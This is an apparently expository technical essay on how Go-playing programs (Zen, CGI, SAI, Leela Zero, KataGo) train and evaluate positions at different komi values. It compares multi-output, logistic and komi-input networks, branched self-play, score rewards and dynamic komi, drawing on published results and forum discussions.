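In Go, a program that is far ahead can give up a point with little effect on its win rate. As the lead shrinks, each further point matters more, until losing one would lose the game. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) gives the example of a one-point mistake that might change the win rate by 5 per cent early in a game but by 50 per cent late in it. The search strongly favours defending a point only when losing it would greatly reduce the win rate. If the opponent keeps playing well, the lead therefore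 tends to shrink towards the smallest margin that the program counts as a win.

Go players have seen this in several generations of programs. Althöfer's online exhibition *Play beyond zero sums* describes the Monte Carlo programs that appeared from 2007 as playing for a half-point win even after gaining a tremendous advantage. For fun, Althöfer let the program build a clear lead and then used the resulting freedom to draw pictures with the stones. Okun, reporting from AlphaGo's 2017 match with Ke Jie, relayed professionals' remarks that the program tends to play slowly when ahead and had let Ke Jie get to within half a point. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) attributes the poor endgame moves of AlphaGo's descendants to their training reward, which ignores the margin of victory.

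A network trained with a komi of 7.5 evaluates a 7-point Black lead before komi as a win for White, but at 6.5 Black wins. A program playing White with this network may therefore let its advantage shrink to exactly that losing result. A program playing Black with it plays too cautiously when ahead, because the network counts only a lead of at least 8 points as a win. When Black leads by exactly 7, the network evaluates the position as lost, so the program may take needless risks in a game it has already won.

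The same drift would explain why both sides so often "won" in Althöfer's experiments with two different winning conditions. In the mailing-list thread that Morawiecki started, Althöfer linked those results to Monte Carlo search's tendency to win narrowly. The experiments used specially designed games, so they are evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size in Go.

The KGS games could not show this effect, because both players played for the same komi. Even perfect players may choose different moves at different komi. Nordic Go Dojo's *Is 'fair' komi necessarily an integer?* constructs a small, artificial position to prove this. At a komi of 7, White can answer a threat by connecting, and the game ends in a draw. At 6.5, the same moves lose by half a point for White, so White has to cut instead.

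Stronger play may also make close games more common, because better players make fewer large mistakes. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a hobbyist's collection, lists later AI estimates for common openings. In the Chinese opening, Black's chance of winning rises from 47 per cent at a komi of 6.5 to 74 per cent at 0.5, or about 4.5 percentage points for each point of komi. CGI's estimate for the empty board rises by about 13 percentage points over seven points of komi, or less than 2 for each. The figures are rough, since the collection's estimated score for the Chinese opening changes by only 4.8 points when the komi falls by 6. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, since each point of komi should decide more games when more of them are close.

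Rewarding the score alone would remove the indifference to margin, but Morandin and colleagues point out that the search could then choose a small chance of a huge win over a large chance of winning by half a point. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo's compromise. Its search maximises the result of the game plus a smaller reward for the score, and this reward levels off for very large leads.

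Such a reward should also reduce the effect of a wrong komi. If White's network rated Black leads of 5 and 7 as equally good wins for White, the score reward would still be higher for the lead of 5, the only one of the two that wins for White at a komi of 6.5. But the win rate itself would still be wrong, so the program could still give up the crucial points to avoid a risk that it wrongly rated as unnecessary.

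## Predicting the result for every komi: the CGI and SAI networks

If Zen's team had retrained its network for a komi of 6.5, it would have needed another network for handicap games at a komi of 0.5. CGI and SAI each use one network trained to estimate Black's chances of winning at many values of komi. CGI's network has a separate output for each komi. SAI, a variable-komi version of the open-source program Leela Zero, predicts two numbers and uses them to calculate the chance at any komi.

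### One game, 41 labels

Wu and colleagues gave CGI's network 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. (A negative komi awards the points to Black.) The outputs share every layer except the last.

The labels come from the final margin. If Black finishes a self-play game n points ahead before komi, every output for a komi below n gets the label "win", and every output for a komi above n gets "loss". One game therefore trains all 41 outputs, as long as it continues until every point has an owner.

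The table below returns to the position from the first section. In this case the game ended with Black 3 points ahead before komi.

| Komi | Label from this game | Black's estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | win | 67.9% |
| 1.5 | win | 60.0% |
| 2.5 | win | 59.9% |
| 3.5 | loss | 51.2% |
| 4.5 | loss | 51.1% |
| 5.5 | loss | 42.4% |
| 6.5 | loss | 42.4% |
| 7.5 | loss | 34.0% |
| 8.5 | loss | 33.9% |

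The labels switch abruptly at a komi of 3, but the estimates fall gradually because the network was trained on many games with similar positions and different endings. Black's estimated chance of winning drops below 50 per cent between komi of 4.5 and 5.5, so the network predicts a lead of 5 points, two more than Black's actual lead.

The estimates of Black's chance of winning are almost equal for komi of 5.5 and 6.5, and the estimate for 7.5 is about 8 percentage points lower, as area scoring requires. The design doesn't enforce these steps, or even prevent the estimate from rising with komi. The network learned both the steps and the downward trend from the labels.

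To play at 6.5 instead of 7.5, the program reads a different output. This removes the error in komi but not the error in counting, because all the labels are based on area scoring. The outputs also cover a limited range of komi, so Wu and colleagues, who took a handicap stone to be worth about 7 points, tested handicaps of no more than four stones.

### What the extra outputs gained

Wu and colleagues compared four networks at a komi of 7.5. Two of them had extra outputs that predicted the probability that Black would own each point on the board at the end of the game. Each pair of networks played 500 games at one second per move, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

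| Network | Squared error | Wins against the single-output network |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | 0.3539 | – |
| 41 outputs | 0.3461 | 60.4% |
| Single output, with ownership | 0.3537 | 60.6% (see below) |
| 41 outputs, with ownership | 0.3481 | 67.6% |

The published results list 66.6 per cent for the single-output network with ownership and, elsewhere, 39.4 per cent for its opponent, which add up to 106 per cent. The 66.6 is probably a misprint for 60.6, which fits the stated margin of error better.

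The 67.6 per cent is therefore the combined effect of two additions, each of which seems to give about 60 per cent by itself. When the three improved networks played each other, none won more than 52.8 per cent, which is too close to even to rank them. The squared errors can't rank them either, because ownership clearly made the program stronger but hardly changed the error, while the 41 outputs cut the error by about 2 per cent.

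All of these games used a komi of 7.5, for which the single-output network already had the right labels, so the gain in strength can't come from correcting an objective shift. More likely, the shared layers learn more from each game when a loss by half a point and a loss by twenty have different labels. The benefit at a changed komi was small in the previous section's replay of half-point games.

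### A lead and a steepness

SAI needs far fewer outputs because it assumes a shape for the curve. The first *SAI* paper, which tested the idea on a 7-by-7 board, uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. From Black's point of view, the chance of winning from position s at komi k is

V_k(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − k))).

The network predicts α and β for each position. The number α is Black's expected lead before komi. When the komi equals α, the exponent is zero and Black's chance of winning is 50 per cent. The steepness, β, determines how much that chance changes with each point of komi.

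Suppose the network predicts a lead of 7:

| β | Black's chance at 6.5 | Black's chance at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

One point of komi makes little difference when β = 0.1, because the game is still open, but it decides the game when β = 10, because the lead is practically certain to be 7. Morandin and colleagues regard 10 as about the highest useful value, since one point can at most turn a certain loss into a certain win. On a 19-by-19 board, they put the lowest useful value at about 0.01, because even a very weak player could not lose with a bonus of 361.5 points.

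A logistic curve with two parameters can describe an open position well. If we average CGI's estimates for the position above in pairs (5.5 with 6.5, 7.5 with 8.5, and so on), a curve with α = 4.27 and β = 0.176 matches every average from −2 to 12 komi to within a quarter of a percentage point.

But the curve can't reproduce the steps. At komi of 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 it gives 44.6, 40.3 and 36.2 per cent, while CGI's network gives 42.4, 42.4 and 34.0. The curve spreads each drop of about 8 percentage points evenly over two points of komi. It would therefore predict only half the correct change in an open position when komi switches from 7.5 to 6.5 under area scoring. The problem goes away late in the game, when β can rise until the curve is almost a single step.

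The logistic shape also implies that the likely margins cluster around one value. Suppose a large group is equally likely to live or die, leaving Black either 30 points ahead or 30 behind. Black's chance of winning is then 50 per cent at a komi of either 0.5 or 20.5. CGI's outputs could stay level between those two komi values, but a logistic curve always falls as komi rises.

In one of the 7-by-7 test positions, Black leads by 13 points, but a network that misjudges a seki could put the lead at 49 or at 5. Thirteen strong SAI networks gave leads with a standard deviation of 6 points. Their average β was low, at 0.57, so their curves at least showed that the score was uncertain. A sample of ordinary Leela Zero networks gave win rates spread almost evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and a win rate alone does not show whether the estimate is reliable.

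But a high β is not always justified. In another test position, Black leads by 5 points, so White wins comfortably at the usual 7-by-7 komi of 9.5. The SAI networks put the lead at 7.1 on average, partly because many of them favoured a familiar-looking move that costs White a point. Their average β was 3.4. A network with these values would correctly give Black almost no chance at 9.5. At 6.5 it would give Black an 88 per cent chance, although White still wins with best play. An evaluator can therefore be right at one komi and badly wrong at another, even when it is designed to handle both.

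### Training on branched games

CGI's labels come from the margin, but SAI learns only from who won at the komi of each game. A win rate at one komi is not enough to determine both the lead and β. If Black's chance at a komi of 7.5 is 73 per cent, a lead of 8.5 with β = 1 and a lead of 17.5 with β = 0.1 both fit. At a komi of 10.5, the first pair gives Black a 12 per cent chance and the second gives 67 per cent.

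Training therefore has to include similar positions played at different komi. Starting games from an empty board with an extreme komi is a poor way to get them, because one side is losing from the first move. Morandin and colleagues warn that such games "may well be weird, wrong and useless for training".

Their solution is to have the program play a complete game at a komi near the fair value, then branch from some of its positions, chosen at random. Each branch is a new game with the komi set to the network's current estimate of the lead. For example, if the network puts Black 20 points ahead on the board in a game with a komi of 7.5, that game is practically decided, and its result is little help in telling whether the true lead is 15 or 25. In a branch with a komi of 20.5, Black must finish more than 20 points ahead on the board to win. The branch is then added to the training data with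 its own komi and winner.

This produces close games at a wide range of komi, all starting from positions that arose naturally. The early 7-by-7 runs were weaker than ordinary Leela Zero runs on the same board. Results improved with the ninth run, in which the team gave every position the same 2.5 per cent chance of starting a branch instead of favouring lopsided positions.

In finished and nearly finished 7-by-7 positions, the best networks then estimated the lead to within about half a point of the true value, with β above 5. According to the extended 9-by-9 *SAI* paper, the team could not get this result without branching. On the empty 7-by-7 board, the estimated lead was about 9, the accepted fair komi.

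KataGo's developers later used a similar method. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes training KataGo on a single Go problem by starting self-play games from chosen positions. The developers set the komi in each game to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, because they wanted to find the best score, not just a win.

### Results on the 9-by-9 board

For 9-by-9 Go, the team made two training runs on two computers with entry-level graphics cards. The first run took about 1.5 million games. The program played two complete games for every branch. Both runs converged to a fair komi of 7.

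The conference version of the 9-by-9 paper, also titled *SAI*, reports matches in which three strong networks played themselves and three weaker networks at increasingly unfavourable komi. The table shows the average results for games against two of these opponents, with colours alternating and komi starting at 7.5.

| Points of komi against the strong network | Wins against itself | Wins against the weakest opponent |
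|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 16.4% |

Even the weakest opponent was better than a strong amateur, so SAI's 64 per cent win rate after giving away 6 points is impressive. SAI also beat the professional Hayashi Kozo 3–0 at a komi of 7.5. It won four of five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength. It won as White at komi of 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5 and as Black at 13.5, and lost as White at 1.5.

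These results show that one network can play well at many komi, but not how much of that ability comes from α and β, since no fixed-komi program played the same matches. Morandin and colleagues suspect that some of it comes from the policy, which also learned from the branched games.

Another experiment better shows how much the wrong komi can weaken a program without rollouts. SAI can evaluate positions at a virtual komi that it sets itself, which pushes it to win by more points. At the most extreme setting, it always uses the komi that would make the current position even. With this setting, it won 22 per cent of games against the normal version of the same network, down from about 50 per cent. Playing White against the weakest opponent, it still won 81 per cent of games, and its average winning margin rose from 7.5 points to about 31.

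This change of objective is deliberate and, in lopsided positions, much larger than one point, so it is weak evidence about Zen's case. But it shows that the damage depends on the opponent, since a much stronger player can pursue the wrong objective and still win.

A milder setting averages a player's chances of winning over all the komi between the real one and the one that would make the position even. Two strong amateurs, who did not know which program had played which game, examined 20 wins by this version of SAI and 20 by Leela Zero, all against the weakest network. SAI had won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. The amateurs found no inferior moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero was still the stronger program, winning 359 of its 400 games against SAI.

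The full-sized board was a harder problem. SAI's code page warned users that its 19-by-19 version would be "quite weak for many months".

### The dispute over re-scoring old games

Branching takes a lot of computation because every branch has to be played. In the mailing-list thread that Morawiecki started after Zen's loss, Tristan Cazenave asked why Zen's team could not keep its self-play games and score them again at the new komi. He argued that the policy network that had played them did not use komi to choose its moves, so the change should make no difference. Álvaro Begué suggested a network with several outputs for several komi, and Wu and colleagues later built essentially that.

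Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero and later co-authored the first SAI paper, agreed that this could work if every game continued to a final position that a program could score reliably. But he doubted that a policy network playing without search would pass first at exactly the right time, which can matter under Japanese rules. He also asked whether a player half a point behind wouldn't choose different moves from one half a point ahead.

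Cazenave is right about these games. If the players ignore the komi, the change in play (the bracket in the first section's formula) is zero, so the new labels are exactly right for those players.

Pascutto argues that those are not the players whose results we want to predict. The policy doesn't take the komi as an input, but its moves may still reflect the komi it was trained with. AlphaGo's policy, for example, improved through games whose winner was decided at a komi of 7.5. Scoring such games at 0.5 shows how often Black would win if both sides still played as they would at 7.5.

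The error should be larger in games played with search. Suppose Black could win by 20 points but, needing only 8, plays safely and finishes 9 ahead. Re-scoring the game at a komi of 10.5 makes it a loss for Black, who could easily have won at that komi. A branch at 10.5 would give Black a reason to keep the extra points. Morandin and colleagues have this situation in mind when they object that re-scoring requires perfect play for points.

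Two of their other objections are weaker. One is that training 41 win rates on a single game is "not a robust approach". The 41 labels all come from one margin, so they are not 41 independent pieces of evidence, but each output is still trained on all 30 million games, as many as a network with a single output would be.

They also write that re-scoring does not allow the network to estimate β. This is true of a single game, whose labels switch from win to loss at one point. But margins vary across games, and their spread determines β, the steepness of the curve. This is how CGI's network, trained entirely on re-scored games, produced a curve with a clear β of 0.176. The danger is instead that the spread is wrong because the players were aiming at another komi.

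In SAI's fourth game against Oh Chimin, played at a komi of 1.5, the first 15 moves were the same as in the third game, played at 3.5. On move 16, SAI chose a different point. Morandin and colleagues take this as confirmation that SAI's evaluations depend on komi. But one move is weak evidence, because SAI's search ran on two threads and may not repeat itself exactly even at the same komi.

Against the middle one of the three weaker networks, the strong networks won a larger share of games as White when the komi was lowered: 71.3 per cent at 7.5, 83.3 per cent at 5.5 and 85.8 per cent at 3.5. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a separate, larger set of games at 7.5 gave 70.5 per cent. If the moves had stayed the same, lowering the komi could only have turned White's wins into losses, so at least one side must have played very differently, and by enough to outweigh the lost points. When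 the strong networks played copies of themselves or the strongest of the weaker networks, White's results worsened as the komi fell, as expected.

Re-scoring therefore looks reasonable when the komi changes by one point and the games are played by a policy that ignores komi. Branching is more useful when the komi changes by many points or the games come from a full search. How much more useful is unknown, because neither team trained the same network on both kinds of label. The SAI team would have needed extra work to do so, because most of its self-play games ended in resignation and had a winner but no final margin to re-score.

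## Giving the network the komi as an input: Leela Zero and KataGo

CGI's network estimates Black's chances at 41 values of komi at once, and SAI's calculates a curve of Black's chances as a function of komi. KataGo's network takes the komi as an input and estimates the chances at that komi alone. Leela Zero, the program SAI is based on, was trained only at a komi of 7.5, but its users found an input that they could use to represent other values.

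### Fractional colours in Leela Zero

Leela Zero's network receives each position from the perspective of the player to move, as maps of that player's stones and the opponent's, plus two inputs that indicate whether that player is Black or White. Normally one of these two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. Every training game had a komi of 7.5, and the colours are otherwise interchangeable, so the two inputs in effect indicate whether the 7.5 points go to the player to move or to the opponent.

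Users who wanted another komi set the inputs to fractions. Let t be the input for White and 1 − t the input for Black. If the scale between the two settings were even, the player to move would receive

15(t − ½)

points. Setting both inputs to one half would then simulate a game without komi. With Black to move, t = 1/15 would simulate a komi of 6.5.

Training does nothing to make the scale even. Write g(s, t) for the network's output in position s. The training data contain only t = 0 and t = 1, so the function

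g(s, t) + t(1 − t)h(s, t)

fits them exactly as well as g does, whatever h is, because the extra term is zero at both ends. In between, the output could be almost anything.

In a settled position where Black is to move and leads by 7 points before komi, Black loses at t = 0 and wins at t = 1. The estimate should jump from a loss to a win at a komi of 7, where t = 1/30, but a jump at any other point would fit the training labels for this position just as well. The network can put the jump in the right place only if it has learned something more general, such as estimating the lead and adding a fixed multiple of t. It may have done so. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, lightvector (David Wu, KataGo's author) thought that the network almost certainly calculates something that correlates very well with territory.

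In practice, fractional inputs worked at least some of the time. In *Experimental LeelaZero*, Uberdude (2018) tried a version by the GitHub user alreadydone that could play at different komi. At zero komi, it gave Black a 60 per cent chance of winning from the empty board, close to CGI's 63 per cent at 0.5 komi. Uberdude also used it to review a famous game by the nineteenth-century master Shusaku, who played without komi. It rated one of Shusaku's moves about 5 percentage points worse than the alternative that human experts had long recommended. The review suggests that the evaluations were sensible, but a bad move is usually bad at any komi, so it does not show that the network drew the line between winning and losing at the right score.

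A month later, another user, jokkebk, posted a game in which an account called LeelaZeroT had played at the level of a weak amateur. Jokkebk believed the account used the variable-komi version, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. The game was apparently a handicap game, and programs of this kind can also play badly when they are far behind.

Lightvector later recalled that smaller Leela Zero networks tended to behave reasonably at fractional values, while some of the later and larger ones gave nonsense. He was not sure of this memory, and only guessed that the reason was that larger networks have more freedom to bend between the two settings they were trained on. The guess is plausible because, in a typical network, the output before the last step is made up of straight segments as t varies, and a larger network can have more of them. In KataGo's 2020 release notes, *Bigger board sizes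 (just for fun)*, lightvector raised the same possibility about boards larger than any in KataGo's training. He again offered it as a caution, without measurements, and added that all the networks still seemed very strong.

### How KataGo learns about komi

KataGo's komi input is almost the same as Leela Zero's fractional one. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* defines it as the komi divided by 15, positive if the player to move receives the komi and negative if that player gives it. This equals t − ½ in the notation above. The important difference is that KataGo's training games cover the values in between.

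For most games, KataGo draws the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, cuts off anything more than 3 points from the mean, and rounds to the nearest whole or half point. This formula gives a komi of 6.5 in about one game in six and 7.5 in another one in six. In 5 per cent of games the standard deviation is 10 instead, so that training includes some extreme values. But a komi of exactly 0.5 still comes up in fewer than one game in a thousand, so for that komi the network relies largely on what it learns from nearby values.

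The program also varies other rules, such as how repeated positions are handled and whether players may capture their own stones, and gives the network the current rules as input. Board sizes range from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. A separate input combines the parity of the komi and the board. On an 18-by-18 board, for example, area margins are normally even instead of odd, so lowering komi from 7.5 to 6.5 matters very little.

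Because the network receives the komi of each game as an input, the results include any change in how it plays, which avoids the main objection to re-scoring old games. KataGo's developer, lightvector, thought randomising the komi very likely had only a limited effect on learning speed and strength. He did it mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games.

Handicap games are less well covered. Black gets up to three free moves at the start of 5 per cent of games, but in nine out of ten of these KataGo adjusts the komi to compensate. Black therefore has an uncompensated advantage in only about one game in 200.

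Despite this variety in komi during training, KataGo's test for promoting a new network uses only a komi of 7.5. A candidate replaces the current network in self-play if it wins at least 100 of 200 games against it. These games vary the board size and other rules, but not the komi, so a candidate could get worse at 6.5 and still pass. A large decline seems unlikely, because the training data keep covering 6.5. KataGo's published matches against Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo would not reveal one either, because they also used 7.5.

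In *AI Training* (2022), a forum thread, lightvector explains that in later training KataGo starts from its current estimate of fair komi, then moves it randomly up or down. A small share of games get a much larger change, which can produce no komi, double komi or a komi for Black. The program also randomises between Chinese and Japanese rules. Starting from the estimated fair komi should help most on small boards, where the fair value can be several points away from 7.

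KataGo still has limits at extreme komi. In June 2025, its training site asked volunteers to install an update that made crashes less likely in such games. The advice in the release notes for a special 9-by-9 network also suggests that accuracy falls near a threshold. To test whether White can make any living group against a large handicap, the notes recommend a komi of 78.5, not 80 or 80.5. The board has 81 points, so the lower value keeps the network well away from a komi above 81, where White would win without a single living stone.

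The komi input also has only the meaning it was given in training. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a network for a variant in which Black tries to hold the entire board and White tries to live anywhere. The network's developer changed the program and its inputs, and anyone who runs the network in ordinary KataGo has to set the komi to 20, although the true komi would be near 360. Entering the true komi would give the network an input with a different meaning.

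### Predicting the whole range of scores

As well as the chance of winning, KataGo's network predicts a probability for every possible final score. Two penalties train this output. The first depends on the probability the network gave to the exact score. The second is

Σₓ [P(score < x) − A(x)]²,

where P is the network's prediction and A(x) is 1 if the actual score was below x and 0 if not. Lightvector describes its purpose as pushing the prediction towards the final score. If the network is certain of a score that is 2 points off, the sum is 2, and if it is 20 points off, the sum is 20. The first penalty treats both mistakes alike.

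The second penalty closely resembles CGI's training. A final score below x means the player would have lost after giving up x more points, so each term in the sum is the squared error of a win-or-loss prediction at a different komi. CGI uses 41 komi values and KataGo uses more than 800.

KataGo's score prediction does not learn the odd-and-even pattern of Go scores as easily as CGI's outputs do. This is probably because each of CGI's outputs has its own final weights, while KataGo uses the same weights for every score. Lightvector considers the pattern very hard for the network to learn alone, so the program marks which scores are normally possible. According to lightvector, the marker is mostly cosmetic and makes little difference to playing strength.

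Predicting scores and the owner of each point makes KataGo stronger. In two-day training runs, removing both predictions lowered its rating by 190 Elo points, equivalent to losing about 75 per cent of games against the full version. The rating games used a komi of 7.5, so the benefit came from learning more from each game, as with CGI, and not from correcting for a change in komi.

The score and win predictions could also show how much players adapt to a new komi. With the komi input set to 7.5, the re-scored estimate is how often the predicted scores would give Black a win at 6.5. With the input set to 6.5, the win estimate can be read directly. If both predictions are accurate, the difference between these estimates is the bracketed term in the first section's formula, which measures the change in play.

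KataGo's early score estimates show how much the players' objective can affect the margin. KataGo's release notes from January 2020 describe a position in which Black gets a free stone. The stone should be worth about 14 points, twice the fair komi, but older networks might estimate a lead of 20. They were correctly predicting the average score in self-play, where the losing side loses about 6 more points by taking risks. Anyone who re-scored those games to find a fair komi could therefore overcompensate White by about 6 points.

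In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector explains how this can mislead someone reviewing a game. Suppose a player in an even game makes a mistake that loses exactly 4 points. A simple continuation would now lose by 4, but a program playing to win chooses a complicated one that sometimes wins but loses by 20 points on average. The average score then makes the 4-point mistake look like a 20-point one.

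KataGo therefore began to train its networks to estimate the lead, which is the number of points that would make the game even. When komi changes by one point, the lead should change by exactly one, but the average score need not. Lightvector expected this change to make training several per cent less efficient. In a later post in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, he reported that a new test run had underestimated score differences instead of overestimating them. The average score therefore depended on the network as well as the position. Users now see the lead, but he kept the average score in the calculation that chooses moves because he worried that replacing it might be mathematically unsound.

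### Adding the score to the result

In choosing a move, KataGo's search adds two rewards. If x is the player's final score after komi,

u_win(x) = 1 for a win and −1 for a loss,

u_score(x) = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here b is the width of the board and x₀ is the score the network expects when the search begins. The constant c sets how much the score matters. It was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. Because the final score is unknown, the search averages the second reward over a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that the network predicts.

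A guaranteed win is worth 2 more than a guaranteed loss, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. In the table, this rate converts the value of extra points on a 19-by-19 board into percentage points of winning chance, assuming c = 0.4 and a known final score.

| Points above the expected score | Score reward | Equivalent in winning chance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7 |
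| 5 | 0.066 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.207 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 0.352 | 17.6 |

The score reward cannot exceed 0.4, so it matters most when moves have similar winning chances. Suppose one move is certain to win by half a point, while another has a 30 per cent chance of winning by 60.5 points and otherwise loses by 10.5. The second has the better average score, 10.8 points against 0.5, so a program that maximised only the score would choose it. But with x₀ = 0, KataGo's total reward is about 1.01 for the first move and −0.39 for the second.

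A program that gets no reward for score has the opposite problem. On Jane Street's blog, lightvector writes that when every move looks almost certain to lose, AlphaZero-style programs have no basis for choosing a move and play extremely badly. KataGo can still try to lose by less, which keeps it close enough to win if the opponent makes a mistake.

Under this formula, the score reward gives little protection against a wrong komi. Near the expected score, increasing Black's lead from 5 to 7 points is worth only about as much as 1.3 percentage points of winning chance, so overestimating the better move's risk by 2 percentage points is enough to cancel the reward.

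### Playing for a false komi

Dynamic komi is an older way to keep a program from playing carelessly when it is far ahead or behind. The program evaluates positions with a komi different from the real one, so that the game looks close and its estimates distinguish better between moves. This deliberately shifts the objective by changing which final scores count as wins.

Wu and colleagues describe two methods that Baudiš developed for programs that use rollouts. One changes the komi by all or part of the rollouts' average score, so a player who is 20 points behind might get most of those points back. The other moves the komi one point at a time until the estimated winning chance falls within a chosen range, such as 45 to 50 per cent.

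CGI's 41 outputs make it possible to adjust komi in one step. Wu and colleagues average each output with the rollouts' win rate and, if the result at the real komi is outside the range from 45 to 55 per cent, find the nearest komi at which the game looks close enough. The program then moves a fraction of the way there. At move i, the fraction is

1 / (1 + e^(8(i/361 − 0.45))).

This gives about 97 per cent of the adjustment at the start, 80 per cent at move 100, 30 per cent at move 200 and 13 per cent at move 250. The fraction falls because a false komi becomes more dangerous as the game becomes settled.

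To test these methods, Wu and colleagues played CGI against one of its earlier versions. In handicap games, the new version played White at a komi of 0.5. Each result in the table comes from 250 games, with a margin of error of about 4 to 6 percentage points.

| How CGI set the komi | Even games | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real komi only | 80.8% | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
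| One point at a time | 82.0% | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| From rollout scores | 80.0% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| From the 41 outputs | 83.2% | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |

The method based on the 41 outputs raised the average win rate across the four handicaps from 41.3 to 49.3 per cent. With 1,000 games on each side, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues judge this method slightly better overall than the one based on rollout scores, which averaged 48.5 per cent, but the gap between the two is too small to show which is better. In even games, where the real komi already gives useful estimates for much of the game, none of the methods made a clear difference.

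Moving the komi one point at a time did not help. Wu and colleagues think the komi adjusted too slowly because each change had only a small effect on the rollouts' win rate. In a three-stone game, Black has two extra stones, worth about 14 points each, and moves first without giving White the usual komi of about 7 points. White starts roughly 35 points behind, so a program that changes the komi by one point per move would need about 35 of its own moves to offset that deficit.

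Wu and colleagues also tried dynamic komi with a network that had a single output, for a komi of 7.5. With this network, the program could apply the false komi only to the rollouts, much as Zen's team did in Osaka. The method based on rollout scores averaged 42.8 per cent over the four handicaps, and the other method, adapted for this network, averaged 41.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra outputs are clearly superior. They may well be, but the single-output network was also weaker in even games, and there is no result for it in handicap games without dynamic komi. Its lower strength could explain some of the gap.

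KataGo could use dynamic komi by changing one input, but its score reward has a similar effect without a false komi. Because x₀ follows the expected score, the reward always changes fastest near the likely result, even if one player is 40 points ahead. u_win still uses the real komi, so a narrow win always has a higher utility than a narrow loss.

For handicap games, KataGo also trains with different amounts of search for the two players. The stronger side learns to complicate the game against a weaker opponent, and the weaker side learns to play safely. White gives a handicap because the other player is likely to make more mistakes, and this training accounts for those mistakes in a way that a change in komi cannot.

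### KataGo against perfect play

A network that takes komi as an input can still misjudge a game decided by one point. Husna and Müller (2025) tested this in *Analysing KATAGO*, using Go endgames that another program can solve exactly. They began with 22 difficult problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play.

They also used a version of these problems with clearer boundaries between the parts of the board, and two larger sets of mostly easier positions, one from perfect play in nine of the modified problems and the other from parts of a single problem. The table shows how often KataGo, using a strong network, chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

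| Positions | Number | Network alone | With a search of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The easier positions often have 4 to 10 winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two, which accounts for much of the difference.

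High accuracy on single moves does not guarantee a win. Husna and Müller had KataGo, this time with a search of 500 positions, play full endgames against the exact solver. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of the games that started from the perfect-game positions. Small error rates add up when one mistake loses the game. At 98.3 per cent accuracy per move, the chance of playing six moves in a row correctly is about 90 per cent.

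More search did not reliably fix the errors. When Husna and Müller increased the search from 100 to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one original problem, the only winning move was K1. After searching more than 200,000 positions, KataGo ranked a losing move first and estimated White's chances at below 40 per cent for every move it considered. In another problem, it found a winning move with a moderate search and then switched to a losing one, while its estimates for the losing moves stayed high.

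Husna and Müller found many of the mistakes in endgames with long corridors of similar value, where KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. These artificial positions are unlike most of the games it was trained on, so the errors are at least partly due to an input shift. The komi was correct throughout, so the results don't measure the effect of a wrong komi, but they show that a network given the right komi can still make mistakes near the threshold.

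A direct test of the komi input would use the same solved positions but vary the komi by a point in each direction. A good network's estimate should switch between nearly 0 and nearly 1 at the correct value. Husna and Müller propose a similar test for future work, checking separately whether KataGo's estimates approach 1 for winning moves and 0 for losing ones.

KataGo has changed a great deal since the version they tested. Its volunteer training run began in November 2020 and has produced more than 95 million games, and the site added strong new networks in March and April 2026. KataGo's release notes from May 2026 list faster training methods and experimental support for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that a transformer network has since come out and misreads complicated fights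 less often. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of these networks on endgames decided by half a point.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) is less suited to measuring such small errors. It uses KataGo at a komi of 7.5 to find mistakes in games by professionals and programs, but counts only losses of at least 3 points. One of its analyses also leaves out positions where either side has more than a 90 per cent chance of winning, because programs that play only to win may give up points there without risking the game.

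*KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) offers indirect evidence that close positions remain difficult. Most of the lines that KataGo had evaluated as draws stayed that way, but many of the largest changes were among moves that had previously looked close to a draw. This is partly because an estimate near 50 per cent can move a long way in either direction. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lightvector says that an estimate of 70 per cent in the books means KataGo is still unsure, because a solved position would be a win, a loss or a draw.

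He also explains why some errors are much harder to remove than a mismatch in komi. KataGo still misjudges some groups of stones that form a loop, even though its developers have added many examples by hand. The number of liberties, the shapes of the eyes and the positions of neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for the examples to cover them all. Komi, by contrast, is a single number, so a training program can cover its whole useful range by drawing a new value for each game.

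## KataGo and the rules for ending and counting a game

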